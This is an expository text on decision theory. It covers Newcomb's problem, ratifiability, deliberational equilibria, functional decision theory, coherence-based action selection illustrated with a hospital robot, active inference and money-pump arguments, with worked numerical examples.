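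People who take both boxes usually reply to the argument about money that the predictor rewards irrationality. Arntzenius adds that the evidential formula can make people poorer too. Suppose Mary bets on many Yankees games at the odds above, and before each bet a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win it. If she hears "you will win", the Red Sox bet has an evidential score of 2 and the Yankees bet has 1. If she hears "you will lose", the Red Sox bet has −1 and the Yankees bet has −2. If she follows the evidential formula, she therefore always bets on the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents a game, while someone who ignores the announcements and bets on the Yankees gains an average of 70 cents.

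This shows that the argument about money doesn't always favour the evidential formula. Mary can reply that, among people who have heard the same announcement, those who bet on the Red Sox do better by $1. They do worse overall because they hear "you will win" much less often. Which group looks rational therefore depends on whether we compare people before or after the announcement.

Some philosophers think a perfect predictor would end the dispute, because the agent would in effect be choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,000. Howard Sobel disagrees, since anyone who took only the closed box would still have left $1,000 behind.

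Ellery Eells tried to show that the formulas do not really conflict. If the robot has a voltmeter, it can read the drop in voltage directly, and its choice then gives it no further evidence about the cell. Similarly, an agent in Newcomb's problem might know the beliefs and desires that led to both its choice and the prediction. Once it takes these into account, its choice is no longer evidence about the closed box, and taking both boxes has the higher evidential score too. Philosophers call this the "tickle defence" because it relies on the agent noticing some inner sign. It fails if the agent does not know itself well enough. Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* develops models of deliberation in which the defence works. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the formulas may still conflict if the predictor knows more about how the agent decides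 than the agent does.

### Testing a choice against itself

Jeffrey came to think that his formula picks the wrong option in problems like Newcomb's, and in 1983 he proposed a further test. An agent should ask what it would believe once it had finally decided on an act, and whether the act would still be best given those beliefs. If so, the decision is ratifiable.

Jeffrey did not define this precisely within his system. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, gives an exact version. First we score any option b on the supposition that the agent has settled on a:

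U(b given a) = sum over K of P(K given a) × u(b and K)

Option a is ratifiable if U(a given a) is at least as high as U(b given a) for every option b.

In Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent has decided to take only the closed box. That box then has a 99% chance of containing the million, so taking it alone scores 990,000 and taking both boxes scores 991,000. Taking both scores higher, so taking one box is not ratifiable. If the agent has decided to take both boxes, the chance of the million is 1%. Taking one box then scores 10,000 and taking both scores 11,000, so taking both is ratifiable.

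Unlike transitivity, this coherence test applies to single actions. It checks whether a choice fits the beliefs that come with making it. Jeffrey had hoped to get the causal answer without using causal ideas, but the exact definition requires them. As Skyrms points out, someone has to identify the states that the agent cannot influence, and that requires a causal judgement. Once that judgement is made, the agent could just use the causal formula.

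More than one option can also pass the test. The robot with the worn cell has two ratifiable options. If it has settled on delivering, delivering beats recharging by 9 to 8, and if it has settled on recharging, recharging beats delivering by 8 to 5. In Skyrms's "Nice Demon" example, a demon foresees perfectly which of two acts the agent will choose and attaches a reward to it, worth 1 for the first act and 2 for the second. The other act would earn nothing. Both acts are therefore ratifiable, although the reward for the second is twice as large.

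In other cases no option is ratifiable. The most famous is *Death in Damascus*, which Gibbard and Harper based on an old story. A man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. Death works from an appointment book, compiled weeks in advance from very reliable predictions, and the man will die only if the book lists the city he is in. He can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, but either choice is strong evidence that the book lists the city he chose.

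In Soares and Levinstein's version of the case (*Cheating Death in Damascus*, 2017), staying alive is worth $1,000 to the man, travelling to Aleppo costs $1, and Death's predictions are perfect.

| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 1,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 999 | −1 |

If the man settles on staying, he becomes certain that Death will be in Damascus, and fleeing beats staying by 999 to 0. If he settles on fleeing, he becomes certain that Death will be in Aleppo, and staying beats fleeing by 1,000 to −1. So whatever he decides, he will wish he had decided otherwise. The evidential formula still favors staying, which scores 0, over fleeing, which scores −1 because it costs a dollar.

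Skyrms proves that this instability limits what an agent can know about itself. If an agent knows that it will end its deliberation by choosing an option with the highest expected utility, and knows how it will break ties, then it must already be certain that it will choose a ratifiable option. The man in Damascus has no ratifiable option, so he cannot know both of these things about himself.

### Deliberation as a search for equilibrium

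Skyrms, Arntzenius and Joyce respond to cases like this by treating deliberation as gradual. When an agent finds one option better, it becomes somewhat more confident that it will choose that option, treats this as new evidence, and recalculates the scores.

Suppose the man is 90% confident that he will stay, and therefore 90% confident that Death will be in Damascus. Staying scores 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, and fleeing scores 0.9 × 999 − 0.1 × 1 = 899, so he becomes more inclined to flee. When his confidence that he will stay has dropped to 70%, the scores are 300 and 699, so he becomes still more inclined to flee. At 50.05%, his beliefs and scores are in equilibrium, because both options score 499.5 and he has no reason to change his inclination again.

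Arntzenius shows that at least one equilibrium always exists if there are finitely many options and states and the agent revises its beliefs continuously, so that a small difference in its initial beliefs makes only a small difference to its final ones. This follows from Brouwer's fixed point theorem, by which any continuous map from a space such as a solid ball to itself leaves at least one point unmoved.

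Arntzenius applies the method to an example by Andy Egan. Johnny can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. Pressing is worth 10 to him if he is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, because he would die too. Not pressing is worth 0. He thinks there is only a 1% chance that he is a psychopath, so pressing has a causal score of 8.9. But he thinks that only a psychopath would be likely to press. If he decides to press, the chance that he is a psychopath rises to 90% and the score for pressing falls to −89. If he decides not to press, the chance falls to zero and pressing scores 10. With these numbers, he is in equilibrium when he thinks there is a 1 in 11 chance that he is a psychopath and about a 10% chance that he will press.

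Both options score 0 in equilibrium, so it is hard to say what Johnny should then do. Joyce thinks he may choose either and that later regret would not count against his choice, but then the method fails the verdict test because it excludes neither option. Arntzenius thinks the theory assesses how confident Johnny should be that he will perform each act, not the acts themselves. He admits that this view is "odd, to say the least", and it has trouble with the object test because Johnny is choosing between pressing and not pressing. Ahmed and Wedgwood reject both responses because they think deliberation should end with an option.

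Tossing a coin is ratifiable if Death cannot foresee how it will land. But Skyrms warns that the predictor might foresee the result, or might foresee the decision to toss and respond to it, and that tossing the coin might cost too much. In Soares and Levinstein's version, Death does foresee the result, so the man dies whichever way the coin lands, and almost half the time he also wastes a dollar on the journey.

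The result of deliberation can also depend on where it starts. In the Nice Demon case, an agent that is 90% confident of choosing the first act gives it a causal score of 0.9 and gives the second act 0.2. Deliberation will lead it to choose the first act and get 1, when it could have got 2 from the second. An agent that starts less than two-thirds confident in the first act will choose the second. Arntzenius therefore adds that an ideally rational agent is always in an equilibrium with the highest available utility. This gives the right answer here, but deliberation no longer explains why the agent reaches that equilibrium.

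Isaac Levi makes a more basic objection. He thinks an agent cannot assign probabilities to its own acts while still deciding between them. If so, there is no gradual shift of confidence to model. Joyce answers that a deliberating agent may have such probabilities, although we cannot always measure them by offering bets, because a bet on what the agent will do can change what it does.

Dmitri Gallow and David Barnett propose a more direct way to handle unstable cases with two options. They measure how far each option beats the alternative if the agent chooses it, and recommend the option with the larger margin. We can apply this rule to all the cases so far.

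| Decision | Option | Its own score if chosen | Score of the alternative | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Closed box only | 990,000 | 991,000 | −1,000 |
| | Both boxes | 11,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Death in Damascus | Stay | 0 | 999 | −999 |
| | Flee | −1 | 1,000 | −1,001 |
| Johnny's button | Press | −89 | 0 | −89 |
| | Do not press | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| Nice Demon | First act | 1 | 0 | 1 |
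| | Second act | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Robot with a worn cell | Deliver now | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| | Recharge first | 8 | 5 | 3 |

This rule scores each act by how well it compares with the alternatives if it is chosen, and it always gives a definite and fairly sensible answer. Jack Spencer objects that the rule sometimes forbids an option that the agent will in fact choose and that has the best prospects given that choice. For example, if the robot is already certain that it will deliver, it has good evidence that the cell is sound, and delivering beats recharging by 9 to 8. The rule still requires it to recharge, because recharging would have won by more if the robot had been going to recharge.

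### Plans and policies

A choice can also fail to fit with what the agent will think later. Arntzenius argues that an agent should find an option as desirable now as the agent expects to find it in the future. Tastes can still change under this principle. Someone who likes bananas today and will like oranges tomorrow can ask for an orange for tomorrow's lunch. The principle forbids them from asking for a banana when they know that tomorrow morning they will wish they had asked for an orange. Arntzenius relies only on a weaker version, which says that learning something new should not by itself produce an expected change in how desirable an option is.

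The evidential formula violates even the weaker version. Before anyone opens the closed box, taking it alone scores 990,000 and taking both scores 11,000. Yet the agent knows that once it has seen the contents, whatever they are, it will think taking both is better by 1,000. Arntzenius proves that the causal formula avoids this if the states are specified finely enough. New information then affects only the probabilities of the states, and a rational agent's current probabilities already equal the average of those it expects to have later.

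But an agent that uses the causal formula has a different problem with plans. Suppose it hears about Newcomb's problem before the predictor makes a prediction based on the agent's plan. Planning to take one box makes the million likely, so the agent should adopt that plan. Once the predictor has filled the box, though, taking both scores 1,000 more, and the agent no longer endorses its plan. Arntzenius's proof does not cover this case, because what changes is the agent's influence over the prediction, not its information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal decision theorist can accept this result by holding that it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, even though taking one box is irrational when the time comes.

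Other decision theorists conclude that the agent should score policies instead of acts. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation the agent might face. Soares and Levinstein defend a theory of this kind, functional decision theory, which builds on Wei Dai's "updateless" and Eliezer Yudkowsky's "timeless" decision theories. The agent regards itself as running a decision algorithm, and it considers what would happen if that algorithm had a different output. For a policy π, we can write the score as

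F(π) = sum over states s of P(if the agent's algorithm followed π, s would hold) × u(π and s).

Soares and Levinstein explain the idea with two psychological twins in separate rooms, who can each cooperate or defect. Each twin does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent using the causal formula defects, because its choice has no effect on its twin. A functional decision theorist cooperates, because both twins run nearly the same algorithm, and if that algorithm's output were "cooperate", both would cooperate. The same kind of reasoning favours taking one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor has modelled the agent's algorithm. In Damascus, it favours staying, because Death will be waiting in whichever city the agent chooses and fleeing costs a dollar.

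Scoring policies gives the same answers as the evidential formula in these three cases, but the two methods differ in a problem called XOR Blackmail. An honest predictor finds out whether a house has termites, which would cost the owner $1,000,000. The predictor also foresees whether the owner would pay $1,000 on receiving a certain letter, and sends the letter if the house has termites or the owner would pay, but not both. Once the letter arrives, paying is a sign that there are no termites, so the evidential score is −1,000 for paying and −1,000,000 for refusing. But paying does not get rid of termites. If one house in a hundred has them, owners with a policy of refusing lose $10,000 on average. Those with a policy of paying lose $10,990, because they have termites just as often and also pay the $1,000 whenever they do not.

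A policy can require an act that looks absurd at the time. Arntzenius imagines a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are open, and the predictor rewards people who would take only one even after seeing the money in both. He calls such people insane, and thinks their ending up richer is no evidence that they are rational. An agent that scores policies from before the prediction would also take only one box, since that policy is worth about $1,000,000 and the alternative about $1,000. Defenders of this approach have to say that leaving a visible $1,000 behind is rational because it belongs to the best policy. Many causal decision theorists reply that an agent directly controls only what it does now, so a sequence of choices is rational if each choice in it is rational.

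Soares and Levinstein's theory also has a technical gap. To score a policy it will not follow, the agent must work out what would happen if its algorithm had an output that it logically cannot have. They say that a full version of the theory needs an account of such suppositions and of when two algorithms are similar enough to count as the same. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem gets its 99% record from a personality questionnaire and has never modelled the agent's algorithm. The evidential and causal scores stay the same, but the score for a policy depends on whether the questionnaire tracks the algorithm closely enough, and the theory does not yet specify how close that is.

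## Can an action be scored by how well it fits the agent's other attitudes?

All the formulas so far start from utilities that the agent already has. Coherence as fit is more ambitious, because the agent would work out what to do, and to some extent what to want, from how its attitudes bear on one another. *Deliberative coherence* (Millgram and Thagard 1996) describes a program that makes decisions this way.

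In one story, a decision theorist named Howard can't decide whether to accept a job at Harvard. When a philosopher named Ernest asks why he doesn't just calculate which choice maximises his expected utility, Howard replies that this is a serious decision.

Their main objection is that utilities derived from preferences can't explain those preferences. If "moving has more utility for Howard" only summarises his preference for moving, it doesn't explain why he has that preference. They also think people choose goals to fit their actions as well as actions to fit their goals. Someone who likes running every day might take up the goal of running a marathon, although the marathon was never the reason for the running.

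The philosopher David Velleman reached a related idea by asking what makes something an action. Velleman (2014), in *Responses to Critics*, imagines someone who is crying uncontrollably, realises what there is to cry about, and then settles down to have a good cry. The crying becomes an action when the person's sense that it is an intelligible thing to do begins to guide it. On this view, an agent deciding between several actions aims to do whichever makes most sense to it. The agent also needs some ordinary motive, such as grief, because the drive to understand oneself only reinforces or opposes existing motives.

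Velleman develops this view in *How We Get Along*. In a review of the book, Hazlett (2009) objects that a hungry person who bites into a bagel simply wants to eat it and isn't trying to do something intelligible. Velleman can answer that the aim of being intelligible mostly guides action unconsciously. Hazlett's other worry is harder to dismiss. If agents should do what makes sense given how they now see themselves, a committed racist who can't make sense of sharing a drinking fountain seems to have a reason not to share it. Any purely internal standard of coherence allows this. Velleman's view also provides no way to measure how much sense an option makes, so it can't settle close cases.

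### Splitting attitudes into accepted and rejected

*Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (Thagard and Verbeurgt, 1997) measures how well an action fits an agent's other attitudes by representing beliefs, goals and actions as nodes in a network. Positive links join nodes that fit together, such as an action and a goal it would help to achieve, and negative links join nodes that clash. Each link is weighted by its strength.

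The agent then splits the nodes into a set A that it accepts and a set R that it rejects. A split satisfies a positive link if both ends are in the same set, and a negative link if the ends are in different sets. The score of the split is

W(A, R) = sum of the weights of the satisfied links, ignoring minus signs,

and the agent should choose the split with the highest score. To score a single option, we can take the best split that accepts it and rejects its rivals.

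Suppose the hospital robot has five nodes, for its two options, its two goals and its promise to the nurse:

- "deliver" and "recharge" clash, with weight −1;
- "deliver" supports "medicine on time", with weight 0.8;
- "recharge" supports "battery kept up", with weight 0.6;
- "deliver" supports "keep the promise", with weight 0.5.

If the robot accepts "deliver", "medicine on time" and "keep the promise" and rejects the other two, it satisfies every link and scores 2.9. If it accepts "recharge" and "battery kept up" and rejects the other three, it also satisfies every link, because a positive link is satisfied when both its ends are rejected, so the two options tie.

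In every such network, swapping the accepted and rejected sets leaves the score unchanged. Blokpoel and van Rooij (2025), in the textbook chapter *Coherence*, illustrate how odd this is with a person who reverses every belief. The person now thinks that the Moon is made of cheese and that Amsterdam is not the capital of the Netherlands, but by this measure is exactly as coherent as before.

Thagard and Verbeurgt's remedy is to favour some nodes from the start. In a "foundational" problem, the agent must accept the favoured nodes. In a "discriminating" problem, accepting them carries extra weight, but the agent may still reject them if they fit badly with everything else.

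We can give the robot a sixth node, "serve the hospital", which it must accept. This node supports "medicine on time" with weight 0.9 and "battery kept up" with weight 0.4, so the link weights now add up to 4.2. The table shows what each link contributes to the best split for each option.

| Link | Best split with "deliver" | Best split with "recharge" |
|---|---|---|
| deliver – recharge (−1) | 1 | 1 |
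| deliver – medicine on time (0.8) | 0.8 | 0 |
| recharge – battery kept up (0.6) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| deliver – keep the promise (0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| serve the hospital – medicine on time (0.9) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| serve the hospital – battery kept up (0.4) | 0 | 0.4 |
| Total | 3.8 | 3.4 |

Delivering now scores highest. In the best split that accepts recharging, the robot still accepts "medicine on time" as a goal even though it rejects the only option that supports that goal. This lowers the score by 0.8, whereas giving up the goal would lower it by 0.9.

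### What the fixed node is doing

Each option's score depends on a chain of two links. If the robot recharges, it has to break the chain from "serve the hospital" through "medicine on time" to "deliver", and loses the weaker link, 0.8. If it delivers, it has to break the chain through "battery kept up" to "recharge", and loses 0.4. It can satisfy all the other links either way.

The weights on the fixed node therefore function as utilities. If we swap them, so that the battery gets 0.9 and the medicine 0.4, recharging wins by 3.8 to 3.6. Thagard and Millgram's program DECO behaves similarly on Howard's problem. They gave every supporting link the same weight. When they treated scientific understanding, Howard's own happiness and his family's happiness as desirable in themselves, the program favoured moving, but it favoured staying when they added comfort to these goals.

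Surprisingly, the promise has no effect on the robot's choice. Its 0.5 appears in both columns, because a robot that recharges can reject the promise along with the delivery. The promise matters only if something fixed supports it. With a link of 0.3 from "serve the hospital" to "keep the promise", delivering would score 4.1 to recharging's 3.4, instead of 3.8 to 3.4. So in this network, fitting with many other attitudes helps an option only if those attitudes connect to something the robot can't give up without lowering the score.

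The network also combines weights differently from expected utility. Suppose the weight of the link between an option and a goal is the chance that the option achieves the goal, and the weight of the link between the goal and the fixed node is the goal's importance. Delivering has a 0.5 chance of achieving a goal of importance 0.5, and recharging has a 0.9 chance of achieving a goal of importance 0.4. Expected utility multiplies chance by importance and favours recharging, by 0.36 to 0.25. The network compares the weaker link for each option, which is 0.5 for delivering and 0.4 for recharging, so it favours delivering. A defender could deny that the weights are chances and degrees of importance, but would then have to explain what they measure.

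Even the clash between the two options is only a weight that the robot can trade against others. If that weight were below 0.4 instead of 1, the best split would accept both delivering and recharging, which the robot can't do at the same time. Each link joins two nodes, so the model can't represent a clash among three or more, as Thagard and Verbeurgt acknowledge. For example, the model can't represent the conflict when a robot has time for any two of three errands but not all three, because no two of them clash.

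### Agents that maximise coherence

Thagard's principles describe which nodes should support each other, but they don't give a formula for the weights. Joseph, Sierra and colleagues (2009), in *Deductive coherence and norm adoption*, consider this one of the theory's main drawbacks, and they derive weights from logic instead. Two propositions support each other if one of them, perhaps with extra premises, implies the other. In the simplest case, where α and some extra premises together imply β,

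weight = (2 × truth of "if α then β" − 1) / number of extra premises.

Truth comes in degrees here, and the degree of truth of "if α then β" is 1 − (degree of α) + (degree of β), capped at 1. Suppose the robot holds "I recharge" to degree 0.9 and "the battery is kept up" to degree 0.6. The conditional is then true to degree 0.7, and the weight is 0.4 with one extra premise or 0.2 with two. If α has degree 1 and β has degree 0, the weight is −1.

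This makes the weights exact, but only once someone has supplied the degrees. Logical implication is also the wrong relation for some practical choices. If two corridors both lead to the ward, a robot choosing a route should treat them as competing options, even though taking one doesn't contradict taking the other. Joseph (2011), in *Coherence-Based Computational Agency*, makes the same point about intentions that independently serve one desire, and leaves a formal treatment of this practical kind of coherence for later work.

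Joseph, Sierra and Schorlemmer's *A Coherence-Driven approach to Action Selection* uses coherence to improve the belief–desire–intention model, a common design for software agents. An agent built this way picks a desire and forms a plan to satisfy it. It may discover only then that the plan conflicts with its other intentions, in which case it has to drop the plan and try again. A coherence-driven agent selects beliefs, desires and intentions together, so it can pass over a strong desire for a weaker one that fits better with the rest.

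In one case study, Joseph and colleagues modelled two regions of southern India that share water under a treaty. One region was represented as a coherence-driven agent, which broke the treaty when doing so was more coherent with its beliefs and goals. Joseph also compared coherence-driven players with human players and a nearly optimal program in a game on a grid. The coherence-driven players did about as well as the humans. This shows that the design can work, but Joseph admits that the experiment was not enough to show any specific advantage of using coherence.

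Language models can now supply some of the weights. Huntsman (2025), in *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments*, had ChatGPT 4 rate how consistent pairs of statements were in the case of the USS *Vincennes*, whose captain had to judge in 1988 whether an approaching aircraft was a hostile F-14 or an airliner. Earlier researchers had set ratings by hand, and Huntsman judged the model's ratings better in each of the four largest disagreements. For example, the researchers had treated "the aircraft was an F-14" and "the aircraft was taking off" as inconsistent for technical reasons, although both can obviously be true.

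This helps with links between factual claims. But the robot's choice depended on the 0.9 and the 0.4, and checking statements for consistency doesn't establish how much the goals matter, which is what those numbers represent. Huntsman's examples also need something outside the network to determine which side of the split to accept. In an analysis of a White House meeting about the war in Ukraine, the best split put three of six statements on each side, and he broke the tie by accepting one statement as an established fact.

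### Reproducing a preference ranking

A theorem from 2009 seems to show that coherence can do everything utility can. Given a ranking of finitely many outcomes, we can build a network whose best split accepts only the top one. Joseph's full proof starts by constructing the weights.

1. Make each outcome a node, and let n be the number of outcomes. There must be at least three.
2. Give each outcome o a rank r(o), the number of outcomes that it is at least as good as, including itself.
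3. Join every pair of outcomes o and p with a negative link of weight −n^(r(o) + r(p)).

We can apply this to three of the robot's options by treating each as an outcome. The robot ranks a full recharge highest (3), then a five-minute top-up (2), then delivering now (1). The link between recharging and topping up has weight −3⁵ = −243, the one between recharging and delivering has −3⁴ = −81, and the one between topping up and delivering has −3³ = −27. All the links are negative, so a split satisfies those between options on opposite sides.

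| Accepted option | Satisfied links | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Recharge fully | 243 + 81 | 324 |
| Top up | 243 + 27 | 270 |
| Deliver now | 81 + 27 | 108 |

The general proof has two parts. First, accepting a better outcome alone always scores higher than accepting a worse one alone, because the better outcome's links are heavier. Second, accepting anything else along with the best outcome lowers the score. Each added outcome no longer counts its link to the best one, but now counts its links to the outcomes still rejected. The weights grow so fast with rank that the loss is always larger than the gain.

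The theorem is correct about the top outcome, within limits. The symmetry problem remains, since accepting the top-up and the delivery while rejecting the recharge also scores 324. The theorem also requires a single best outcome. If two of four outcomes tie for first place and the others have ranks 2 and 1, the best splits accept one of the tied outcomes together with one of the two worse ones.

A more important limit is that the weights depend only on how the options are ranked. The three options had expected utilities of 0.8, 0.78 and 0.7, but utilities of 0.8, 0.71 and 0.7 would give the same network, so the network can't guide choices between gambles. We also had to know the whole ranking before we could set any of the weights. Like a representation theorem, this result turns existing preferences into a score. It doesn't show that fit among an agent's other attitudes would have produced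 those preferences.

Joseph tries to go further with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. If the sum is 10 and only two offers are possible, a purely selfish proposer ranks keeping 8 above keeping 5, and the network accepts the 8–2 split. Joseph then adds a belief that represents a custom of fairness, and the network now accepts the 5–5 split, although it still contains the original ranking. Joseph argues that a utility function would need new preferences, and it isn't clear how to compute them.

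The example shows that a network can combine a ranking with other considerations, but the result depends heavily on Joseph's setup. The added belief amounts to "the offer is 5", already very close to the conclusion. Before adding it, Joseph also shrinks the weights that represent the ranking to at most a quarter, while the strongest new links have weight 1. Joseph still had to decide how much fairness should count against money, and did so through this scaling.

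### Finding the best split

With six nodes, we can check every split by hand. But each extra node doubles the number of splits, and a network of 100 nodes has about 1.27 × 10³⁰. Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that finding the best split is NP-hard, so no method can do it efficiently in every case unless P = NP, which computer scientists very widely assume is false.

They proved this with MAX CUT, a problem known to be hard. The task is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that the links between the groups have the greatest possible total weight. If every link in a coherence network is negative, finding the most coherent split is the same task. An efficient method for finding the most coherent split would therefore also solve MAX CUT efficiently.

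Thagard and Verbeurgt describe several faster methods that approximate the best split. The simplest places the nodes one at a time, each on the side where it adds more weight, but the result can depend on the order. Another treats the nodes as units in a small neural network, which raise or lower each other's activation until the activations settle. It isn't guaranteed to find the best split, but it worked well in their tests. Networks with more than 150 propositions settled in fewer than 200 rounds. A third method, semidefinite programming, guarantees a split with at least 87.8% of the highest possible score.

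That guarantee isn't strong enough to settle the robot's choice. Delivering scores 3.8, and 87.8% of that is about 3.34. The best split for recharging scores 3.4, so a method could meet the guarantee and still pick the wrong option. Blokpoel and van Rooij explain that a split with nearly the highest score can differ from the best one in arbitrarily many nodes. They add that no efficient method can keep the number of wrongly placed nodes below a fixed limit in every case, again assuming that P is not equal to NP.

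Van Rooij and Wright argue in *The Incoherence of Heuristically Explaining Coherence* that appealing to shortcuts like these rests on conceptual confusions. If people make reasonable decisions by maximising coherence, a procedure that sometimes gives a quite different answer from the most coherent one does not help much to explain how they do it. The objection has less force for an artificial agent with a small network, because Huntsman finds the best split exactly in networks of the size that researchers usually study. But coherence as fit was supposed to take all of an agent's attitudes into account, and a small network requires someone to choose which of them are relevant.

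### Dropping a belief to fit a decision

Because the agent chooses its beliefs and actions together, it can make a decision more coherent by giving up a belief that counts against the decision. Joseph and colleagues accept that this may happen and compare it to cognitive dissonance, in which people adjust their attitudes to justify what they have done.

We can see the danger by adding the belief "the charge will run out" to the robot's network, with a link of −0.5 to "deliver". This makes no difference, though one would expect it to count against delivering. The robot can satisfy the new link by accepting "deliver" and rejecting the belief, so delivering still wins by 0.4.

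The warning needs support from something fixed, such as a battery meter reading that the robot must accept. If the meter supports the warning with weight 0.7, a robot that delivers has to break one of the two new links and loses 0.5. Recharging then scores 4.6 and delivering 4.5. But if the meter's support is only 0.3, a robot that delivers can reject the warning and lose only 0.3, so delivering scores 4.3 and recharging 4.2. The robot then sets off believing that the charge will not run out, contrary to the only evidence it has.

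Suppose the hospital cares less about punctuality, so that the link from "serve the hospital" to "medicine on time" drops from 0.9 to 0.6. Recharging now wins by 4.1 to 4.0, and the robot accepts the warning. The battery and the meter reading are the same as before, but the robot has changed its belief about the battery because delivering the medicine on time matters less, which is wishful thinking.

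Thagard and Millgram want to avoid this. They say that factual inferences should rest on evidence and that judgements about facts should feed into decisions, but they leave open how far decisions should influence those judgements. *Belief-Desire Coherence* answers the wishful-thinking objection by giving a special role to "default" thoughts that are part of the creature's basic design. Thagard and Verbeurgt similarly favour observations. But favouring an observation doesn't always protect a belief based on it. The robot dropped the warning even though the meter reading was fixed.

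Velleman is more sympathetic to wishful thinking about the agent's own conduct. Believing that you are brave may steady your nerves and so make the belief true. He thinks the mistake is to extend this habit to beliefs that won't fulfil themselves, because the person may then fail to act as expected and suffer from weakness of will. The robot's belief about its battery won't fulfil itself, since being confident about the battery doesn't recharge it.

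The simplest solution is to settle factual beliefs on the evidence before scoring the options. This prevents wishful thinking, but it gives up the idea that an agent should adjust all its attitudes together. It also brings the method much closer to expected utility, where the probability of an outcome doesn't depend on how much the agent wants it.

### Active inference

Active inference, a theory that grew out of neuroscience, scores actions by fit in another way. The agent has a probability distribution Q for what it expects to happen if it follows a plan π, and a distribution P that gives high probability to the observations it prefers. It chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy, G. In one common form, which *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) divides into an "expected utility" term and an information term, this means choosing the plan with the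 highest

−G(π) = expected value of log P(o) + expected information gain,

where o is what the agent will observe and the expectations use Q. The information gain measures how much the observation is expected to change the agent's beliefs about the hidden state of the world.

The logarithm of an observation's preferred probability acts as its utility. To give the robot its original utilities of 10, 8 and 0, we make the preferred probabilities of the three outcomes proportional to e¹⁰, e⁸ and e⁰, or about 88% for "on time", 12% for "late" and 0.004% for "stranded". The robot's predictions form a separate distribution, so it still expects a 70% chance that the charge would last, and its wish to be on time doesn't make it more confident in its battery.

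| | Expected log P(o) | Information gain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver now | −3.13 | 0.61 | −2.52 |
| Recharge first | −2.13 | 0 | −2.13 |

In the first column, recharging scores exactly 1 more than delivering, as it did when the scores were 8 and 7, because taking logarithms only shifted both scores by the same amount. Delivering gets 0.61 for information because the robot would find out whether the charge lasts, whereas it would learn nothing from recharging.

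The information term makes the scale of the utilities matter, although von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem leaves the scale arbitrary. If we halve the utilities to 5, 4 and 0, recharging is ahead by only 0.5 in the first column. The information gain is still 0.61, so delivering now scores higher overall. Whoever chooses P therefore also decides, perhaps without meaning to, how much utility the agent should give up to learn something. An expected utility maximiser doesn't need that judgement, because it values information only for its effects on outcomes, including the outcomes of its later choices.

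*Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) writes G as risk plus ambiguity minus novelty. Ambiguity is how unpredictable the observations are even when the state is known, and novelty is how much the agent expects to learn about the parameters of its model. Risk measures how far the outcomes that the agent expects diverge from the ones it prefers:

risk = expected value of log(Q(outcome) / P(outcome)).

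This is the most literal measure of fit in the theory. If the robot were certain to arrive on time, its risk would be about 0.13. If it had an 88% chance of being on time and a 12% chance of being late, its risk would be almost zero, because these chances match P. So when the other two terms are zero, the robot should prefer this 12% chance of being late to certainly being on time. An expected utility maximiser would never have this preference, because it ranks "on time" above "late".

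*Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) presents expected free energy as a combination of Bayesian decision theory, which covers costs, and optimal experimental design, which covers information. The cost term is expected utility in another notation, and the information term adds a preference for learning. *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (2025), which compares active inference with microeconomics, likewise describes an agent that maximises both the information value of its observations and the expected log-probability of the ones it prefers. Fit with P can guide the robot only because someone has already put the robot's preferences into P.

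Agents can also differ in how they choose an action once their plans are scored. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) describes agents that turn the scores into probabilities over plans, then take the action with the highest total probability across all plans. For example, the best plan might have probability 0.4 and begin with delivering, while two others have probability 0.3 each and begin with recharging. The agent would then recharge, because recharging has a total probability of 0.6.

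The plans are often fixed sequences of actions. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* points out that a score for a fixed sequence doesn't represent how the agent would change course after seeing something new. The robot might sensibly set off, check its charge halfway and turn back only if the charge is low. To score that plan, it has to consider what it would do after each possible reading.

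## What does an agent lose if its preferences are incoherent?

A proof that expected utility follows from four axioms will not persuade someone who rejects one of them. Defenders of the axioms therefore try to show that an agent that violates them loses something, whatever it wants. If they are right, an incoherent agent will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse by the agent's own standards than another it could have followed.

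### Paying to go in a circle

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When two cups taste the same, the drinker prefers the one with less sugar. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers the sweeter cup. If A, B and C are the cups with one, two and three lumps, the drinker prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

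Suppose the drinker starts with A, and a café owner offers three trades at $1 each.

| Trade | Gives up | Gets | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | $1 |
| 2 | C | B | $2 |
| 3 | B | A | $3 |

The drinker accepts each trade because they prefer the new cup, and ends up with the original cup and $3 less. Philosophers call this a money pump, and the owner can repeat the trades until the drinker has no money left. The argument assumes only that someone who prefers one cup to another would give up some amount, however small, to get it, such as a cent or a few seconds of waiting.

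The preferences also have to stay fixed, as they do for the coffee drinker, who has all three at once. Someone who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and spends weekends in San Jose pays to travel in a circle every week, but simply wants to be in different places at different times.

### Betting on rain

Incoherent beliefs can cost money too. A credence is a degree of belief, given as a number from 0 to 1. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it will not. Suppose also that the agent will buy or sell any bet that pays $1 if won, at a price equal to its credence that the bet will win. It pays $0.60 for a bet on rain and $0.60 for a bet on no rain, or $1.20 in total. Exactly one of the bets pays out, so the agent gets $1 back and loses $0.20 whatever the weather.

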